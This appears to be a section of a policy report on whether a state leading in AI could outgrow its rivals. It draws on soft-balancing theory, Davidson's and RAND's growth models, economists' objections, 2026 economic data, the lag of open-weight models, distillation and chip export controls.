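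*Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) describes the most successful example. Between 1898 and 1936 the United States repeatedly sent troops into Latin American countries, and governments there campaigned for an international rule against military intervention. Washington accepted the rule, with reservations, in 1933 and more fully in 1936. Friedman and Long credit the campaign with a "tidal shift" in American policy that lasted into the 1950s.

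The campaign probably did matter, but other factors also discouraged intervention. The Depression made occupations harder to afford, guerrillas in Nicaragua had made them unpopular, and no European power was then threatening to move in. The United States followed the rule while it saw little to gain by breaking it, but in 1954 it covertly helped overthrow Guatemala's government, and in 1965 it sent troops to the Dominican Republic.

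Paul, He and Wivel (2025), in *Soft balancing in the regions*, respond to the charge that the concept is vague. They argue that soft balancing is a concerted effort to blunt and delegitimise a threatening policy, which separates it from everyday friction. They also argue that without the concept, much of the resistance to the United States after 1991, and to China until 2014, would go unexplained.

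They also concede that scholars have not settled what counts as soft balancing. Later work has made agreement harder by applying the term to the Philippines' policy towards China and even to Turkey's obstruction of cooperation between the EU and NATO. Kai He, one of the three, has proposed a narrower idea, "institutional balancing", for competition through multilateral bodies.

The word "concerted" would exclude Turkey's vote in 2003, although that vote hurt the United States more than any other act of resistance before the war. An act can hurt the leader without fitting the concept. A fair test of the theory would also need cases in which Paul's three conditions held and no state resisted, but supporters have mostly studied cases in which some state did.

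### Resisting American pressure in 2025 and 2026

China mounted the most effective recent resistance. In April 2025, as President Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of car motors and guided missiles. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Within weeks a magnet shortage had stopped production at a Ford plant in Chicago. In May the two governments cut their tariffs on each other by 115 percentage points.

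The same thing happened in the autumn. Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths. On 30 October the two presidents agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

The evidence on China's motive is mixed. China was responding to specific American measures, and it accepted a deal once it got relief, which looks like bargaining. But several of those measures aimed to hold back Chinese technology, and only a very powerful state could have imposed them. China's sacrifice was modest, because rare earths earn it little compared with its other exports. The effect is clearer. American retailers and financial markets also wanted lower tariffs, but they had no reason to care about the subsidiaries rule, so the concession on that rule is better evidence of China's leverage than the tariff cuts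 are.

Canada had much less leverage because it sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on the revenues of large technology companies, most of them American. Canada withdrew the tax two days later. It had wanted the revenue and a fairer tax system, so this was a policy dispute by any definition.

In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. EU governments considered retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and the European Parliament suspended work on a trade agreement. Several of the eight had also sent a few soldiers to Greenland, so the resistance had a small military component. Within days Trump dropped the tariff threat and ruled out using force.

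The European response meets Brooks and Wohlforth's test of motive better than anything that happened over Iraq, because the United States itself was threatening an ally's territory. It is harder to say how much the Europeans achieved, because share prices had also fallen sharply and many members of Congress opposed the plan.

### What the leader has to need

Three of Pape's four instruments work only if the leader needs something from other states. Economic pressure is the clearest example. China could hurt the United States because American factories needed Chinese magnets, while Canada had nothing comparable that it was willing to withhold.

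Many countries have rare-earth ores, but refining plants and the expertise to run them are scarce outside China. AI that could do the work of engineers would ease the shortage of expertise, though someone would still have to build the plants. In the meantime, the leader might depend even more on foreign suppliers, since rapidly building data centres and robots would use large quantities of metals, magnets and chips.

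Denying territory to the leader would become less effective as its weapons gained range. A state that could strike any target from its own soil or from ships would have less use for foreign bases. It would still need a way in if it wanted to occupy a country, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003, and machines that replaced soldiers would need roads and ports too.

Diplomatic entanglement worked in 2003 largely through an ally. Washington sought a second Security Council resolution on Iraq because Tony Blair needed it, and it later wanted peacekeepers from governments that required a UN mandate. A state with a decisive AI lead could replace the peacekeepers with robots. If it also needed no allies, it could ignore the Council, though it might still want other countries' approval.

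Signals of resolve depend on the leader's fear of what a coalition might do later, so they would be most effective before the leader's advantage was complete. Once arming or forming alliances could no longer help its rivals, the threat that Paul saw behind soft balancing would not be credible.

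## Whether the AI leader could outgrow the rest of the world

A state could become too strong for its rivals to arm or ally against, without attacking anyone, if its economy grew so much faster than theirs that they could no longer afford to compete. Tom Davidson examines whether this is economically possible in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

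### How a small lead can widen

Modern economies have grown more or less exponentially, meaning by about the same percentage each year. If two countries grow by the same percentage, their relative size never changes. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and after a century of equal growth it would still be eight times as large.

Growth is superexponential when the percentage itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates it with a formula for an economy's output Y after t years:

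Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so a larger economy always grows faster. If k is 0.03, a leader that starts at size 1 initially grows at 3 per cent a year, and a follower that starts at 0.8 grows at 2.4 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
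| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 33 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

Both economies are on the same curve, with the follower about eight years behind. An eight-year delay leaves a small gap in size when growth is 3 per cent, but an enormous one when the leader doubles in size every few months. Davidson makes the same point with a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If both economies eventually speed up until they double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as its rival.

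The formula cannot be literally true, since it makes the leader's output infinite four months after year 33. The size of the lead depends on how far an economy could follow the curve before something slowed it down. By year 30 the leader is growing at 30 per cent a year, faster than any large economy ever has, but it is still only 3.5 times the follower's size. Most of the gap opens in the next three years, when the formula is least believable.

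Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studied the same kind of curve for AI systems that help to build better AI systems. He showed that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time taken by each turn of the feedback loop shrinks toward zero. In an economy, a turn of the loop means building mines, power stations and factories. AI might make that much quicker, but it could not make it instantaneous. Ord also found forms of growth that keep accelerating without becoming infinite at a fixed date. Under those, a leader would still pull away, but less abruptly.

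### Why AGI could speed up growth

A country can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers, and without people to run them, each extra machine adds less output. AGI would change this if robots could do the physical work. A country could then spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, and use what they produce to build more of them.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found a historical precedent for accelerating growth. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. One explanation is that richer societies supported more people, who had more ideas, which made societies richer. This loop broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Since then,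 income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year. With AI workers, more output would again mean more labour. Estimates of output thousands of years ago are partly guesswork, so the precedent is suggestive at best.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated that growth would accelerate even if doubling the stock of machines and AI workers raised output by only a little more than 60 per cent, because a larger economy can also fund more research. The calculation allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. They gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth, which they define as 30 per cent a year or more, by the end of the century.

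### Trade and the need for half of world output

Davidson's formula treats each country as self-contained. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single large economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with one another, the rest of the world would start three times as large and, by the formula, grow three times as fast. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must already have more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

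He thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. An eightfold gain would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70 per cent of world output. The same calculation would give China about two-thirds.

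Britain's rise is a weak precedent for an AI leader outgrowing the rest of the world. It took four centuries, began from a tiny base, and ended with other countries still producing more than nine-tenths of the world's output. It shows that a technological leader can multiply a small share, which is much easier than multiplying a share of a quarter.

An alliance could reach half of world output more easily. Davidson's round figures are 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, a total of 50.5 per cent. South Korea and Taiwan would add a little more. But the bloc would fall well short without Europe, which the United States threatened with tariffs over Greenland in January 2026. If the bloc did reach half, its members would share the dominant position, so the United States alone would not become impossible to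 balance.

Members of a bloc would also have reason to distrust one another. If 51 of 100 equal economies could band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to their partners. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together. A single country with more than half of world output would avoid this problem, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

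### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade suddenly could reduce output by two thirds. But if every country suffered the same loss, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and it would soon recover because it was growing so fast. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead.

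The reply holds only if the losses are equal. A country that leads in AI may depend more than others on a few suppliers of chips and machine tools, because its lead requires their products. A supplier such as ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait and sell to whichever country came second. If the leader were only six months ahead, waiting might cost ASML very little.

Whether a leader could outgrow the rest of the world also depends on how fast factories can multiply. Davidson considers an AI company with $1 trillion of equipment and nine months before its competitors catch up. Its equipment would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world in that time. He estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, though he later said that a company that had already been through a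 burst of very rapid AI progress might grow faster. At one doubling a year, a country with a quarter of the world's capital would need more than a year and a half to overtake the rest, even if the rest did not grow.

Davidson thinks the argument is strong, especially for a bloc, but he is unsure that it succeeds, mainly because other countries could copy the leader's technology.

### Resources in space

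Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured a large part of the rest would have a far larger economy than any today. Davidson doubts that this alone would make a country dominant. If each country collected energy in proportion to its economy, one with 60 per cent of world output would collect 60 per cent of the energy. Its share would rise only if countries that reached space early could shut the others out, and he leaves open whether they could.

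However, space could make an existing lead permanent. If one country reached 90 per cent of world output because its technology was ahead, others would catch up once technology approached its limits, and the lead would disappear. But if the leader had meanwhile claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, its lead would no longer depend on better technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it would restrain such a country only as long as that country chose to comply.

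### The RAND model of a self-reinforcing lead

Davidson's formula includes only size, so it cannot show which forces would widen or close a lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, models those forces separately. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that reinforces itself until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. Such an advantage does not imply that the leader can force anyone to obey, and Sytsma does not treat it as necessarily permanent.

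The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, with three gaps between them. T is how much better the leader's AI is, D is how much more widely its economy uses AI, and H is how much more hardware it has to run AI on. Y is the resulting gap in income. All are logarithms, so zero means equality and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows, with some of Sytsma's symbols simplified:

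- Change in T = aT + βD
- Change in D = bD + ρT, minus a penalty if D is greater than H
- Change in H = cH + μY

The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap changes by itself. They are negative if rivals catch up through copying and investment. A value of −0.2 means the gap shrinks by about a fifth each year. The other three describe how one gap widens another. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), finds more uses for AI as it improves (ρ), and buys more hardware as its income rises (μ). If hardware runs short, the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so H replaces D in the first equation.

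When hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps depend only on each other. They close if a + b is below zero and a × b is greater than β × ρ. Suppose a and b are both negative, and the deployment gap has settled at the size where its own shrinkage offsets the growth caused by better technology. That size is ρT/|b|, where T is the technology gap. Each year, learning from deployment then widens the technology gap by βρT/|b|, while copying narrows it by |a|T. The technology gap therefore shrinks only if a × b is greater than β × ρ.

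Two of Sytsma's examples show the difference:

- *Development flywheel*: a and b are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. β and ρ are both 0.9, so theirs is 0.81. Either gap would shrink by itself, but together they widen without limit.
- *Scaling wall*: a and b are both −0.25, with a product of 0.0625. β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, with a product of only 0.005. The gaps close, halving about every four years.

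A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel but does not stop it. When hardware is scarce, the lead keeps growing if β × μ is greater than a × (c + μ), and with the flywheel's settings it is (0.09 against 0.02). In a third example, which Sytsma calls a "stable gap", the lead would grow without limit if hardware were plentiful (0.08 against 0.0225) but slowly shrinks when hardware is scarce (0.01 against 0.015). So whether a leader can buy enough chips could determine whether it pulls away at all.

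Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI. Sytsma let each vary from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence to narrow the range. The flywheel is therefore possible, but there is no estimate of how likely it is.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with each run covering 20 simulated years and most input values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In half the runs capital adjusted fast, with investment following productivity at once, and in the other half it adjusted slowly through saving. Each combination of head start and adjustment speed had 500 runs.

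| Head start | Capital | Gap tends to close | Gap tends to widen but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
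| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but the gap still tended to close in about a fifth of runs in every row. In about half of all runs, the leader became 100 times richer than the follower, which means it grew about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years. In the middle column's runs, the gap tended to widen, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer.

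These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive value of *a*, which means that better AI speeds up its own improvement and the technology gap widens by itself. Another 80 came from the loop in which income buys hardware, and only two came from the flywheel. Sytsma drew *a* uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of all runs assumed a positive value.

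Nearly four-fifths of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with only about one in twenty of the rest. The model therefore gives little reason to expect an extreme gap unless one already expects AI research to become self-reinforcing for the leader. The upper limit of 0.50 is uncertain. Sytsma derived it from estimates that automated research would make software progress several times faster, then assumed that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader.

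He also tested what could be done late, once the leader was already five times richer. One package, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand its hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. This is how often each kept the gap below 100-fold at year 20:

| Package | Strength | AI research self-reinforcing | Not self-reinforcing |
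|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In runs where AI research accelerated itself, strong denial that failed to prevent the gap delayed it by only 1.3 years on average. Acting early helped, but strong denial still prevented the gap only about a quarter of the time. The results in the right-hand column look much more hopeful, but they come from only about 80 runs and assume that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can still cut off something the leader needs. China did that to the United States with rare earths in 2025, but few countries have anything comparable.

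### The economists' case against explosive growth

Most economists do not expect even AGI to speed up growth very much, mainly because production contains "weak links", tasks that everything else depends on and that machines improve slowly or not at all. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes this case in the most detail. Jones and Tonetti calculate that automation accounts for most American productivity growth since 1950, because it moved tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. But the tasks left to people limit total output, however good machines become at everything else.

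How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and Jones and Tonetti's preferred value is 0.3. If AI did tasks that now account for a third of output, roughly all the cognitive work, at infinite speed and no cost, total output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3. It would rise by half with an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple with 0.75. The argument therefore depends heavily on a number that economists have estimated only from past technologies.

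They also simulated two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. Even if one country got all of that gain and its rivals none, its 13 per cent lead would not make it impossible to balance. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

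The historical record so far supports the economists. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's observation that American income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth has not sped up. Unlike those inventions, though, AGI could by definition do all the cognitive work of the people using it.

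Estimates of AI's effect over the next decade are generally modest but vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose figures *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites, estimated a total productivity gain of at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned his assumptions and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times as much. Acemoglu relied on early judgements of which tasks AI could do, and AI has since improved greatly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that one weak link, the need for people to check AI's work, might outlast the others.

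However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

National output may also be the wrong measure for rivalry between states. It includes haircuts, nursing and kindergartens, which are hard to automate but do not help a country outgrow its enemies. A government seeking dominance would care most about chips, power stations, robots and weapons. If AI and robots could do every task in those industries, they could expand quickly even while weak links elsewhere held down overall growth. A shortage of skilled electricians or copper could still slow them.

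Weak links can also make a country more vulnerable. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging one link can cause great harm, so an AI that is superhuman at software could do serious damage by hacking the financial system long before it added much to growth. A state might therefore gain a dangerous advantage over its rivals without becoming much richer than they are.

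### The assumption that AI fully replaces labour

Sytsma assumes that AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so no task in his model ever has to wait for a person. This removes the weak-link problem, the main obstacle that Jones and Tonetti describe. He chose the assumption as a limiting case, and it follows common definitions of AGI.

In an appendix he treats human and AI labour as imperfect substitutes and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, though it might come more slowly. This does not answer the economists' objection, because the appendix covers only elasticities above 1, where enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of people. If people still had to do some essential tasks, the elasticity would be below 1. Adding AI workers would then raise output only up to a ceiling, and the leader's wider use of AI could not by itself produce a 100-fold gap.

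The assumption also concerns a complete AGI that can do physical work. The model is not very informative about the years before that, when AI might do most office work but few manual jobs.

### Signs of faster growth in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). That is above the average of 3.1 per cent since 1947, but quarterly growth often differs from the average by more than this, and 4.3 per cent is far below 30 per cent. China, the most likely follower, has been growing at around 5 per cent a year according to official figures, so the leader in AI is not yet outgrowing its main rival.

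Much of the recent growth came from building AI, which is different from AI making the economy more productive. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent and software spending at 9.6 per cent. The net contribution to growth was smaller than those figures suggest because the United States imported much of the equipment (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026).

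Output per hour worked is a better test. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, but by only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing. Over the whole year the gain was 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, income per person would already be growing at 4.2 per cent, so the current figures look more like their slower simulation. The weakness in manufacturing matters because a country would need factories to turn AI into robots and weapons.

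### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Faster AI research could come before faster growth, and it drives nearly all of Sytsma's extreme outcomes. Ord lists examples of AI already writing code for new AI systems, running experiments and finding more efficient algorithms, though he describes them as minor and partial. He adds that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more and more of the designing and building of its successor.

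A speed-up in AI research sustains itself only if each round of progress makes enough research possible to achieve the next, which will need more because the easier discoveries have already been made. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that AI must keep becoming more efficient as well as more capable. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, and without it their number stays fixed and progress slows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that researchers need computing power for experiments and data for training, so a shortage of either could hold back even a very large automated workforce.

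If the loop did sustain itself, a rival a few months behind could fall much further behind in capability, for the same reason that the follower in Davidson's example falls back without slowing down. But this would happen only if the gains stayed with the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can start to accelerate by itself even if no single developer could do so alone. The leader's progress would then depend partly on its rivals', and AI could advance explosively without any one country pulling away.

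## Whether rivals could catch up by copying

An AI leader will not pull far ahead, however fast it improves, if its rivals can copy each advance soon after it appears. A rival can copy a product, learn how to make it, or learn to use it on a large scale, and success at one does not guarantee the others. If a spy stole a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, the spy's government could run the model but would not know how to build the next one. Even a government that could build its own models would need enough chips to run millions of copies, and companies and armed forces able to use them.

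### Why some things are harder to copy

Countries that industrialise late have an advantage because they can install machines that others spent decades inventing, as the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s. Japan, South Korea and China each grew much faster than the United States while they did this. Catch-up usually slows as the gap narrows, because less remains to copy. China's income per person is still about a third of the American level.

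Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in the journal *International Security* in 2019 that latecomers have lost much of the advantage they once gained by copying weapons. Britain commissioned the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships within three years because its steelworks and engineering firms already had most of the necessary skills. A modern combat aircraft has far more parts, which have to work together under extreme conditions. Engineers learn how to make them do so through years of tests and failures, and much of what they learn is never written in a document that a spy could steal.

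The Gillis' main example is the stealth fighter. Chinese hackers stole data on American stealth aircraft, and China could also buy foreign components and study foreign research. But its J-20 entered service only in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and the Gillis judged it inferior, partly because China could not make a good enough engine. China has since fitted its own engines and built more than 200 J-20s, while the United States stopped at 187 operational F-22s, so complexity delayed China but did not stop it. A delay that long would give an AI leader more than enough time if it could disarm its rivals within a year or two.

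An AI model is easier to copy than a fighter jet, since its weights are a computer file and a stolen copy works as well as the original. The machines that make AI chips are harder to copy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former engineers from the Dutch company ASML had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced lithography machine, but that it had not yet produced a working chip.

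A rival that acquires a weapon may also fail to use it well. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap, but older armed groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it.

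On this theory, a rival that copied an AI command system might gain little if its generals refused to change how they fought. The leader's generals might refuse too. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but Germany used them far better in 1940.

Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a technology with many uses, such as electricity or computing, shifts power towards the country that spreads it most widely, even if another country invented it or leads in making it. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States, which spread machine tools through all its industries, overtook Britain. In the 1980s Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but American businesses adopted computers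 more widely and the United States kept its lead.

If Ding is right, a country a few months behind in AI models could still gain more from AI than the leader. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, which would help, though Ding has found that China is worse at spreading new technology than at producing it. His cases also took decades and depended on how many engineers a country had trained. AI that could do an engineer's work would ease that constraint for any country with enough chips to run it.

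### The American lead in late 2026

The best models belong to American companies, which sell access to them but keep the weights secret. Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open models by how long ago a closed model first did as well as the best open one does now.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with the leading models on a single index of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368.

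Other estimates use different tests. The research organisation Epoch AI combined many benchmarks and averaged the daily gap from January to late May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks, some of them private. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on eight private and nine public benchmarks.

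| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best Chinese open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter comparison |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
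| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so private tests tend to show a larger gap. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. In CAISI's tests, it scored 97 per cent on one set of competition mathematics, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78.

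An average can also hide a larger gap in the skills that matter most between rival states. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July 2026, but it was much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing institutes, found it significantly below the newest frontier models. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

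Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was closer on Raschka's overall index, 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no stronger open-weight model had appeared.

All of these figures describe models that the public can use. Raschka and Epoch AI warn that companies may have better ones they have not released. If American companies began keeping their best models for their own research, the public gap could shrink while the real lead grew. These figures would then be least reliable in the situation the dominance argument describes. Chinese companies hold back too, and Alibaba offers some of its models only as a paid service.

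The gap in computing power is wider. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance, the combined power of large groups of AI chips, at about 75 per cent in May 2025 and China's at 15 per cent. With equally good models and software, the United States could therefore have run about five times as many AI workers as China. Segal still counts China as one of two dominant AI powers, but he thinks middle powers such as the European Union, India and Japan will never catch up if new models keep needing enormous amounts of energy, chips and money and AI starts to improve itself.

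### Distillation

Distillation is the cheapest way to copy an AI model without stealing its weights. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and used the examples to improve an Alibaba model.

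Distillation trains a student model to give answers similar to a teacher model's, but it doesn't reveal how the developers trained the teacher, and the student rarely acquires all of the teacher's abilities. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by others. A country that relied on it could follow the leader closely but would find it hard to overtake.

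In September 2026 three American security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies alleged that the companies had made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get around bans on Chinese users, the companies allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and argued that it made DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading.

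The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. This error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

The agencies think Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was released on about 9 June 2026, according to Raschka, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot took useful data from a new American model and trained its own model on it within about five weeks. Kimi K3 still did not catch up with Fable 5. On Raschka's index, it was level with the best closed models of late April.

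When American officials raised distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments. The commerce ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported. Distillation is legal and common, though OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on using their models to build competing ones.

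Reuters found disagreement about how much distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official called it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The timing of Kimi K3 fits either view, since a company needs considerable skill of its own to absorb a rival's outputs in five weeks.

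### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, weakens those controls. An American company's chips do the computing needed to produce each answer, and a Chinese developer can then store the answer and train on it repeatedly. In AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters described Chinese papers and patents in which military researchers had used this method to train systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

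Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026 to close a gap that let Chinese companies use chips they were not allowed to buy. The new rules restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). They also cover sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and require licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

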